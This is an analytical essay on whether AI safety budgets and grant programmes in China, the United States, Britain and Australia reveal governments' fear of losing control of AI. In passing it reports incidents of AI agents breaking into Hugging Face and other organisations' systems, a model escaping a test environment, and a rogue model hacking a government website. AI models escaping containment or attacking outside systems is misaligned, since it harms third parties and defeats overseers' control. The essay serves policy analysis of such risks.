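The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), which mainly supports basic research, has a programme on "explainable and generalizable" AI. It sounds directly relevant, since interpretability was the largest subject in the count of conference safety papers. Two guides show what the programme has offered: the NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) and its Chinese-language successor, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026).

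| | 2025 guide | 2026 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory projects | About 15 at RMB 0.4m | None |
| Key projects | About 6 at RMB 3m | About 5 at RMB 2m |
| Integration projects | About 3 at RMB 8–12m | About 4 at RMB 3–5m |
| Total | RMB 48–60m ($6.7–8.3m) | RMB 22–30m ($3.1–4.2m) |
| Average per year of funding | RMB 12.5–15.5m | RMB 7.3–10m |

The dollar figures use RMB 7.2 to the dollar for both years, and the sums cover direct costs only. The total fell by about half from 2025 to 2026, but the yearly amount fell by a bit over a third, because most of the 2025 money is for four-year grants and all of the 2026 money is for three-year ones.

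The programme also funds hardly any safety research, so the fall is not a sign of waning interest in AI safety. Topics in the 2025 guide include virtual cells, rare diseases and structural materials. Under the 2026 guide, applicants could propose work on fusion reactors, aircraft engines, cancer pathology or proteins that survive extreme heat. Neither guide lists alignment, human oversight or deception by AI systems. NSFC's stated aim is to support China's "dominant position" in international competition over science and technology.

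A few topics come closer. In 2025 NSFC invited research on how large models reason step by step, and in 2026 on why training sometimes becomes unstable. Both could help people understand how models work internally, so they fit the dual-purpose category at best. A 2026 topic on "world models", which predict how physical surroundings will change, includes planning under risk constraints and safe decision-making. But NSFC wants the resulting systems to handle objects and navigate, and research on helping robots avoid collisions may be of little use for understanding models that resist their overseers.

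A larger state programme, the National Science and Technology Major Program on next-generation AI, opened a call for applications in June 2026, with a deadline in mid-July (NYU Shanghai, *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”*, 2026). The programme is meant to make China a world leader in AI and expand its use in the economy and national defence, though it also aims to produce laws and ethical standards. The guide for applicants offers up to 43 projects in six tasks, all on the use of AI in science (新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项专项办公室, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*).

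| Task | Projects |
|---|---|
| AI agents for fields such as drug discovery and plant breeding | Up to 18 |
| Data tools for individual sciences | 10 |
| Data collection from major research facilities | Up to 10 |
| Storage systems for scientific data | 1 |
| Software for moving scientific programs between chips | 1 |
| Detecting and repairing "scientific hallucinations" | 3 |

The last task is labelled "safe and trustworthy", so a count by label would class 3 of the 43 projects, or 7%, as safety. The task covers AI that invents citations, contradicts the laws of physics or proposes infeasible experiments. Teams must build tools that catch at least 90% of false citations and cut the average hallucination rate by at least 15%.

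The title of that task also includes *duiqi* (对齐), the Chinese word for "alignment". Here it means that an AI system's reasoning agrees with mechanisms scientists have established, not that its aims agree with people's intentions. A keyword search would find these three projects and probably count them as alignment research. None of the 43 is clearly about loss of control.

The guide gives no budgets, but applicants must raise at least four yuan from other sources for every yuan of central government money. If a project cost RMB 50m, the central government would pay at most RMB 10m. The rest could come from companies or local governments, so counting the full RMB 50m as central government spending would overstate that spending at least fivefold.

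Provincial guides are harder still to use. Hunan's guide, *2026年度湖南省重点研发计划项目申报指南*, lists the "intrinsic *anquan*" of large models in the same line as new network designs, machine reasoning and AI for science, so nobody can tell how much of the funding is for safety. In Jiangsu's guide, *2026年度省科技重大专项项目指南*, a project on AI for particular industries ends with a request for models that are "safe, trustworthy, compliant and controllable". The project's first targets are for the size of the training data and the accuracy of the model.

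That phrase resembles a common slogan in Chinese writing on national security, "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* suggests that one essayist's use of the slogan reflects concern about losing control of AI. It may, but officials in Jiangsu used much the same words about a product for factories and hospitals, so the slogan alone is weak evidence of that concern.

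These guides cover only part of what the state pays for. The next-generation programme's guide is for a first batch of openly advertised projects, and later batches may differ. The researchers who write China's safety papers are being paid even if no guide called for their papers, and Shanghai AI Lab and the universities have budgets that don't depend on either call.

### Concordia AI's monthly counts

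Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, has produced the most useful counts of those papers. It found nearly 15 a month in early 2024. Its later figures are about 36 for June 2025 and 57 for April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

Concordia counts preprints and published papers that concern the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems, and that have substantial contributions from Chinese authors. This rule is much stricter than ETO's. A rate of 15 a month would come to 180 papers in 2024, when ETO's figures imply about 2,100 from China. Including preprints also makes Concordia's figures more up to date and less affected by the gaps in ETO's coverage of Chinese journals.

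Even a strict rule for counting frontier safety papers includes work on risks other than loss of control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* highlights four papers, on making protein models safe, measuring the risk that AI agents copy themselves, defending models against malicious retraining, and making models forget harmful data. Only the self-copying paper clearly belongs in the loss-of-control category. The other three are mainly about people misusing AI. Four papers chosen for a newsletter aren't a random sample, but they show how varied the 57 could be.

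In its 2024 report, Concordia found that Chinese researchers who test models were paying more attention to power-seeking and weapons, and no longer looking only at toxicity, bias and "content security". This is some evidence of a shift towards concern about loss of control, and it suggests that earlier Chinese testing was largely about what models say. Research on interpreting frontier models seemed more limited than other kinds of work.

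China's monthly output of safety papers nearly quadrupled between early 2024 and April 2026, doubling roughly once a year. The number of safety papers at the three leading machine-learning conferences also doubled, from 370 in 2024 to 744 in 2025, so Chinese researchers may only have kept up with a fast-growing field. To find out, an analyst would need to apply Concordia's rule to other countries' papers.

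Monthly counts are also noisy. If Chinese researchers averaged 50 such papers a month, a month with 57 would be ordinary, and a conference deadline could easily push the count higher. The rise from 36 to 57 is probably too large to be chance alone, but a twelve-month average would show a trend more reliably.

The papers come mostly from universities. Concordia's July 2026 report identified 28 key research groups, up from 11 in its 2024 report, and 20 of them are at universities. Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one paper in ten. The growth shows that more Chinese researchers find safety worth working on, for whatever reason, and that their employers let them, but not that the government asked them to.

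Companies seem less active, at least in public. A column in Jewish World Review cites Concordia's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported any safety test results alongside a release over the past year. The other five may have run tests without publishing them, but the government had not made all ten publish results.

### Why independent groups get almost no money

In the United States and Britain, private donors have paid for a good deal of safety research. Nick Corvino, in an October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, estimates that Western philanthropists give $250m to $600m a year, well above McAleese's figure of a little over $100m for 2024. Independent safety groups in China, he writes, have "basically no money". He argues that this shortage is the field's main constraint, more than any lack of interest. He met talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety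 full-time, but there were no jobs for them beyond badly funded doctoral places and a handful of posts.

China has 539 billionaires with $2.2tn between them, according to a Forbes count cited by Corvino. But Chinese charities received only about $21bn in donations in 2023, compared with $557bn in the United States. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese money, whereas individuals gave 67% of the American money. A committed billionaire can decide to back an unusual cause, but a company that has to stay on good terms with officials is more likely to pick health or education, which together received 62% of Chinese donations.

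China's smaller total of charitable donations would limit private funding for AI safety even if Chinese donors cared about it as much as Western donors do. Corvino's estimate for the West equals between 0.04% and 0.11% of American donations. The same share of Chinese donations would be about $9m to $23m a year. The comparison is rough because his estimate covers the whole West and a later period, but it suggests that the size of the charitable sector alone could account for most of the gap in private funding.

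The law narrows the options further. The 2016 Charity Law requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. A 2023 amendment added that charitable work upholds the Party's leadership, EconoTimes reports. The Overseas NGO Law, also from 2016, requires a foreign non-profit to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public-security authorities. Money for temporary projects must go through the partner's bank account.

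Shawn Shieh, a researcher whom Corvino quotes, found that the Overseas NGO Law shifted many Chinese non-profits from getting 80–90% of their money from abroad to getting 80–90% of it at home. Corvino doubts that Beijing would allow much foreign money into Chinese safety groups even if it fully accepted the case for addressing the risks.

Independent researchers can't easily turn to state grants instead. Applicants to the explainable AI programme of the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) need a senior professional title, and postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and people without a registered host institution cannot apply. NSFC's general rules for 2026 (*申请规定*) allow a researcher in China without a registered host to apply for only two types of grant, and only with a registered institution's consent. Some companies sell safety services, but their customers have little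 reason to pay for research on a danger that may be years away.

The lack of private money is therefore very weak evidence about whether Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI. Both laws date from 2016, long before officials published anything about loss of control, and both apply to charities in every field. Differences in private safety funding between China and the West mainly reflect their rules for civil society.

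### What officials say about losing control

Chinese official documents are more explicit about loss of control than the grant guides suggest. According to Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the 2024 framework said it could not rule out that future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" and the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the internet regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival. Concordia AI reports a third version in September 2026.

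Loss of control is one of many concerns in the 2025 framework. In the same Carnegie Endowment article (2025), Sheehan and Singer write that the framework discusses catastrophic risks in more depth, but also covers the risk that people will stop thinking for themselves or become emotionally dependent on chatbots. TC260's 90-page report on AI agents has a similar mix. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* finds that the report deals mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks, though it also includes limits on how far agents can act alone.

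Senior leaders have also spoken about losing control of AI. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference recounts that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned in July of losing control of AI that improves itself. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang said that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments were slow to regulate, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). Xi attended the World AI Conference for the first time that July and spoke about controlling AI's risks. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that he has stressed managing its "intrinsic and derivative risks", which could include censorship, unemployment and AI escaping human control.

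Other official sources give loss of control a much lower priority. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. A government that agreed could sincerely list loss of control as a risk in its frameworks and still see no reason to spend much on it yet.

China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named six main risks from AI in a September 2026 article and put the security of the regime first, according to a Newsweek account relayed in Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026). The others were attacks on infrastructure, foreign spying, export restrictions, challenges to control over society, and military use. The list doesn't include AI that escapes everyone's control. Chen does warn about models outside China's control, but he means foreign models that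 hostile forces could use to spread harmful messages.

State newspapers criticised American developers' calls for a slower pace that month. China Daily called them a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and the foreign ministry spoke of fearmongering. These objections were about who would benefit from a slowdown, so a government worried about losing control of AI could have made them too.

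### Two readings of the same record

China's charity laws restrict private and foreign donors, which explains why the country has few independent safety groups. But NSFC and the science programmes can fund whatever officials choose, so the laws don't explain why two state guides included stellarators and aircraft engines but no research on overseeing AI. This weakens the reading that the concern is real and the funding system holds it back, although that reading fits the detail of the frameworks, the experts who advise the leadership and the steady growth in papers despite the shortage of money.

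Chinese leaders may instead worry mainly about political control and use the language of safety for it. Chen's ranking, the focus on content and the presence of police researchers on the standards body all support this reading. But a government that cared only about censorship had no need to publish scenarios in which AI copies itself and seeks power. It might have done so to gain influence abroad, since publishing a scenario takes almost no effort. The desire for influence is a less convincing explanation for rules that Chinese companies have to follow.

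One such set of rules, the May 2026 policy on agents, lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to Channel NewsAsia. An agent that its developer can recover does not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, but the same tools would help against one that tried to escape. In September a senior official at the internet regulator came closer to that definition when she warned of frontier models that break out of test environments and attack outside systems.

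China relies on obligations for developers, state-backed standards and outside testing, so companies may bear much of the cost of its safety effort. A small public budget could therefore accompany a fair amount of safety work, as with the EU's AI Office. Chinese policymakers also generally treat AI as something regulation can control. If they believe this, they may worry about loss of control and still think rules are a better remedy than research grants.

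More speeches would not help decide between the two readings, since speeches would be expected under either. To tell the readings apart, an observer needs cases where political control and control over AI systems require different actions.

| What to watch | If concern about loss of control is real | If the concern is mainly political |
|---|---|---|
| State grant guides | Topics on oversight, deception or self-copying | Topics on content, data and reliability |
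| The planned mandatory standard for AI agents | Tests of whether an agent resists being stopped, with no attacker involved | Tests for banned content, data leaks and foreign interference |
| A Chinese model that escapes a test environment but says nothing forbidden | The regulator delays its release or restricts its use | The regulator leaves it alone |
| CnAISDA | Its own staff and access to unreleased models | A continued focus on meetings abroad |

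The escaping model is the clearest case, because China's leaders would have to give up something they value to hold back a successful domestic product. Such a case arose in August 2026, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. If the regulator penalised a model for that alone, an observer would have good reason to think that the fear of losing control was real. If nothing happened in public, the observer would learn less, because officials could have dealt with the company privately.

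In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules on generative AI. This earlier delay shows that Beijing will slow its own industry when it thinks the rules aren't ready. But it is poor evidence that officials were worried about AI escaping control, because it happened a year before the first framework described that risk.

Grant guides are easier to follow because funders have to publish them to attract applicants. Suppose an observer thinks the government is equally likely to have a real fear of losing control or to be concerned mainly with politics. She expects a government with that fear to include a topic on it in 40% of years, and one concerned mainly with politics to do so in 10%. Given these percentages, which are guesses, the lack of such a topic in the 2026 guides should lower her estimate that the fear is real from 50% to 40%,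 whereas finding one would have raised it to 80%. NSFC took applications for its explainable AI programme in March in both 2025 and 2026, so the next guide should appear in early 2027 if it keeps to that timetable.

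## What moves safety spending besides belief

Singapore and the United States differ in wealth, number of AI companies and how researchers win grants. A gap between their safety budgets could come from any of these differences, or from a difference in how worried the governments are. Within one country, wealth, institutions and research habits barely change from year to year, so a change in its safety budget has fewer possible causes.

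Suppose a country's safety budget b in year t is

bₜ = a + β·fₜ + γ·gₜ

Here a covers everything about the country that stays fixed, f is the government's fear of losing control of AI, and g is politics, such as which party is in power. The numbers β and γ measure how strongly fear and politics affect the budget. Subtracting one year's budget from the next removes a:

Δb = β·Δf + γ·Δg

Politics also affects safety spending, so separating its effect from that of belief requires periods when the government changed but the evidence about AI did not, or the reverse. Britain and the United States come close to providing such periods, because both elected new governments in 2024 and the most alarming AI incidents came in 2026.

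### The American institute

President Biden created the American institute by executive order in 2023 to lead federal work on AI safety and trust. On 3 June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* quotes his promise that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The centre has since replaced "AI" in its name with "Super Intelligence".

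| Financial year | Name | President | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI Safety Institute | Biden | $10m |
| 2025 | AI Safety Institute until June | Biden, then Trump | $10m |
| 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Trump | Up to $10m |
| 2027 (request) | Now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Trump | $28m |

The budget stayed the same when the government changed. Much of the work did too, according to Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who wants to establish the centre in law. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* quotes him as saying the centre had "many of the same functions" under both presidents. An analyst who judged by the centre's new name would have concluded in 2025 that Washington had lost interest in safety, even though the budget had not changed.

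The budget didn't rise with the evidence of danger either. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that the Trump administration began by dismissing AI safety. He thinks it took the subject more seriously in spring 2026 because of Mythos, an Anthropic model with dangerous capabilities. Yet Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre still had $10m a year, lacked a permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

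The centre's $10m budget may have stayed flat partly because it is so small. It is about 0.01% of the $81.1bn that the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes for the group of agencies that includes the centre. Congress could easily repeat last year's figure without anyone senior thinking about it. If so, the flat budget is little evidence of what anyone believes.

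The request for 2027 looks more deliberate because it would expand the centre while cutting other programmes at its parent agency, NIST. According to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), the centre's funding would rise from $11m (slightly more than the usual figure) to $28m, while funding for NIST's laboratory programmes would fall by 14%.

But that choice can't have been a response to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because NIST presented the request on 16 June. Presidents usually send their budget requests to Congress early in the year, so Mythos probably had little influence on it either. Gates and Szakal give mostly commercial reasons for the increase, including the global adoption of American AI and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The centre would also test models for cyber, chemical and biological threats and study Chinese models, but loss of control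 isn't listed.

Politics has also affected the centre in ways the budget doesn't show. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Losing a director may have harmed the centre's work more than a modest budget cut would have.

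### The British institute

Britain's Conservative government launched the Foundation Model Taskforce with £100m in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. Labour won the 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute in early 2025. According to the OECD, the new government wanted the institute to cover AI-enabled cyberattacks and other hostile uses as well as its original work.

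In June 2025, after renaming the institute, Labour gave it £240m for four years. It is hard to tell whether this was a rise or a cut, because the initial £100m had no fixed term. Labour and the Trump administration each took "safety" out of the name of the institute they inherited, but kept paying for its work.

The first clear change in the British figures came in October 2026, when the Treasury promised the institute an extra £120m. Labour had been in power for more than two years by then, so a change of party can't explain it. The arrival of a new Chancellor, who may want to fund something new, might be the reason. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) notes that this was John Healey's first Budget in the role.

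### Budgets after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic then revealed that its models had breached other organisations' systems. If budgets track fear of losing control, safety spending should have risen soon afterwards. Britain and the United States are the best places to check this, because both had an institute with a published budget before the break-in.

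| Programme | Before July 2026 | Change by November | Time after OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | £240m over four years | £120m more (50%) | About three months |
| Britain's National Agentic Security Unit | Did not exist | £40m | About three months |
| The American centre | $10m a year | None | More than three months |

The timing of the British spending fits a response to the incidents, but some of the government's other security spending was already rising. In April the UK government (2026) promised £90m over three years for cyber resilience. In May its National Cyber Security Centre announced the Cyber Shield, a network of defensive AI agents, according to ITPro. The Budget's £60m for the shield therefore went to a project the government had started before the break-in.

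The AI Security Institute's increase is harder to explain that way, since the government had planned a flat budget for it only a year earlier. The National Agentic Security Unit is the best evidence, because few governments would have thought to fund a unit to deal with rogue AI agents before such agents had attacked anyone.

techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) puts the Budget's AI security money at more than £415m. Adding the new unit makes it £455m, of which the unit and the institute get £160m, or 35%. Most of the rest goes to biosecurity and cyber defence. Loss of control could account for all of the unit's £40m, but only for part of the institute's £120m.

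The Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British companies, already had up to £500m, and Professional Security reports that it got another £140m in the Budget. That is a rise of 28%, compared with 50% for the institute. Safety testing seems to have become a higher priority for the government, and not just part of a general rise in AI spending, even though the unit's increase was larger in pounds.

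The American figures are harder to interpret because of the budget calendar. Congress had not passed any of its regular spending bills when the financial year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A stopgap law that Trump signed on 2 September funded the government until 11 December. Such laws mostly repeat the previous year's spending, so the centre would probably still have had $10m in November even if every official had feared loss of control.

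The budget calendar is only a partial excuse, because a stopgap spending law can make exceptions. The White House wants exceptions in the next one for munitions, a battleship and missile defence, according to news that appears beside Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. An exception to give the centre its full $28m would cost less than $20m a year, and a White House request for one would be better evidence of urgency than another speech.

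Roll Call shows that Obernolte had proposed closer to $100m a year for the centre in June, before the break-in, and the chairman of his committee already supported an increase. The break-in gave Obernolte a better argument for that sum, and he mentioned it when he repeated the figure at a hearing in July.

Cheaper responses, which needed no new appropriation, came sooner. By 12 October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. NIST announced on its website that the centre had also published guidance on preparing for incidents while training and testing models.

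MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* reports senators' concern that AI models could threaten the financial system by exploiting unknown software flaws. The senators told the Treasury Department to brief them within 180 days of the bill becoming law. But they proposed $59m for its cybersecurity account, the same as in 2026, so the spending figure doesn't reflect their concern.

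NIST was already planning its request for the 2028 financial year in June, so the 2028 request is the first full one that could reflect the incidents. Congress will have changed by then, because Democrats won both houses in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. If the new Congress gives the centre more money, the reason could be the evidence, the new majority or a wish to please voters. A larger request from Trump would be easier to interpret, because he was president both before and after the break-in.

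Australia may be another test. In September it emerged that a rogue OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government health statistics website, The Straits Times reports. Australian governments normally present their budgets around May, so the government might not decide on the new institute's A$29.9m until 2027. An increase then would be slow by British standards but normal for Australia.

### Secret work and company laboratories

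Public budgets leave out most secret work. Defense Daily reports that senators want to add $2.1bn to the 2027 budget for military space launches as a "classified adjustment". Nothing suggests that this money is for AI, but it is 210 times the American centre's budget, and the public can't tell how it will be spent. A government could hide a large AI safety programme in a similar budget item.

Safety testing may also move to secret agencies. A bill from the Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer and a Republican colleague would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Suppose the NSA spent $30m a year on this and Congress halved the centre's $10m budget. Public figures would show spending on safety testing falling by half, even though the total had risen to $35m.

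A government may also spend little because it expects companies to do the safety work. The Associated Press reports that in September Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary agreement. In the ChinaTalk conversation, the China analyst Matt Sheehan says American laboratories do far more testing for the most serious risks than Chinese ones do. He thinks this is partly because Chinese companies are busy complying with rules, while American companies have historically faced few.

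An American official who feared losing control of AI might still see public testing as duplicating work that OpenAI and Anthropic already pay for. That view is reasonable only if the companies can be trusted to report bad results. The Associated Press notes that they can limit what outside evaluators see and stop working with them altogether. A small public budget may reflect confidence in the companies, or unwillingness to interfere with them, as easily as a lack of fear.

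### Prestige, industry and new labels

Safety institutes also give a country influence. techUK, which represents technology companies, had asked the British government to increase the institute's funding, and expects the increase to bring "more credibility on the global stage". HM Treasury argues that the security package will give investors the confidence to build in Britain and encourage businesses to adopt AI. A Chancellor who thought AI would never escape human control could have approved the £120m for these reasons alone.

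American arguments for the centre are often about industry too. In April 2026, members of the House asked for more money for NIST's work on AI. Their letter, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), calls this work critical to keeping the country's edge. According to MeriTalk, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wanted the centre to focus on technical standards because they would help AI spread across many industries. If the centre gets its $28m, the share spent on standards will be a better guide to the government's motives than the total.

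Changes of name can also make spending seem to change when it hasn't. In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official communications. The Pentagon's AI office then became the Super Intelligence Office, but its programmes and contracts carried on as before, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Mentions of "AI safety" in American documents will probably fall sharply in late 2026, whatever happens to the research.

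Some name changes come with changes in the work. In May 2026, NIST dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, which had started with about 200 industry partners. The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) reports that the group would continue some of its earlier work but concentrate on innovation and adoption. An analyst would have to look at what its six new task groups do to find out how much safety work has stopped.

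Relabelling can also make spending look larger. According to techUK, the British Budget repackaged existing money for quantum technology alongside new money for AI security. Similarly, if a ministry moved a £20m hospital software project into a new AI safety programme, its published safety spending would rise by £20m without any new research. A reader could detect the move by tracking individual projects from year to year, but not by comparing programme totals.

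### Rules instead of money

Gottheimer's bill also shows how a government can get safety work done without paying for most of it. Developers would have to give the NSA access to their models, along with details of how they had trained and tested them. The review would take 30 days, extendable by another 30, and a company would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. If a developer expected to earn $10m a day from a new model, a 30-day delay would postpone $300m of revenue, 30 times the centre's yearly budget. Public accounts would not record that postponed revenue.

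The bill targets models that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so even a law this strict might reflect little fear of losing control.

The Trump administration has already held back American models without spending much on safety. In 2026 it used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, according to Transformer. Restricting the country's best AI products sacrifices much more than giving $10m to a testing centre. But the motive is unclear, because Transformer attributes the decision on Anthropic's models to a struggle for influence among officials and business leaders, in which the centre's tests mattered little.

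Governments can also spend money on safety instead of regulating. Before the October Budget, Britain's AI minister promised stronger protections against advanced AI. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. A government that wants AI companies to invest in the country may find it easier to spend £120m on testing than to require the companies to do it. Britain's larger budget may therefore partly reflect a reluctance to regulate.

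### A comparison with asteroids

All of these forces also affect spending on dangers that scientists understand much better than AI. Astronomers can count large asteroids, calculate their orbits and estimate how often one will hit the Earth. The danger hardly changes from year to year, so fear probably doesn't explain changes in NASA's planetary defence budget. If the budget rises while engineers build a spacecraft and falls after the launch, the cause is the construction schedule. An AI institute's budget could likewise rise when it buys computers and fall afterwards.

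The level of spending can also indicate how much a government values the loss. On Chevalier's rough figures, $3bn over ten years halved the risk of an asteroid wiping out the American population in that decade, from about 0.0024% to 0.0012%. In the spending model used earlier, that makes k about 0.23 per billion dollars. If $3bn was the right amount to spend, the government must value the loss, L, at about $360,000bn, or roughly $1.1m per American.

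Suppose the same government thought that AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone in the country over the next ten years. If it valued their lives in the same way and thought safety research would work as well as asteroid defence, its best budget would be

ln(0.01 × 360,000 × 0.23) ÷ 0.23 ≈ 29

or about $29bn over the decade. That is $2.9bn a year, 290 times what the American centre gets.

We can also work backwards from spending to risk. Spending $10m a year would be right if the risk from AI were about 0.0012%, or one in 80,000. The government also pays for other safety research, but including it would change the result little, since even $100m a year would fit a risk of only 0.0015%. On these assumptions, the American government spends as if AI were no more likely to kill everyone than an asteroid is.

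The assumption that AI safety research works as well as asteroid defence is weak, because nobody has shown that any amount of research would keep a superintelligent system under control. In Jones's baseline, halving the removable risk from AI costs about $30tn, 10,000 times what halving the asteroid risk cost. At that cost, and with Chevalier's value for a life, the best budget is zero. A government that believed in a 1% risk could therefore be right to spend $2.9bn a year on safety research or to spend nothing.
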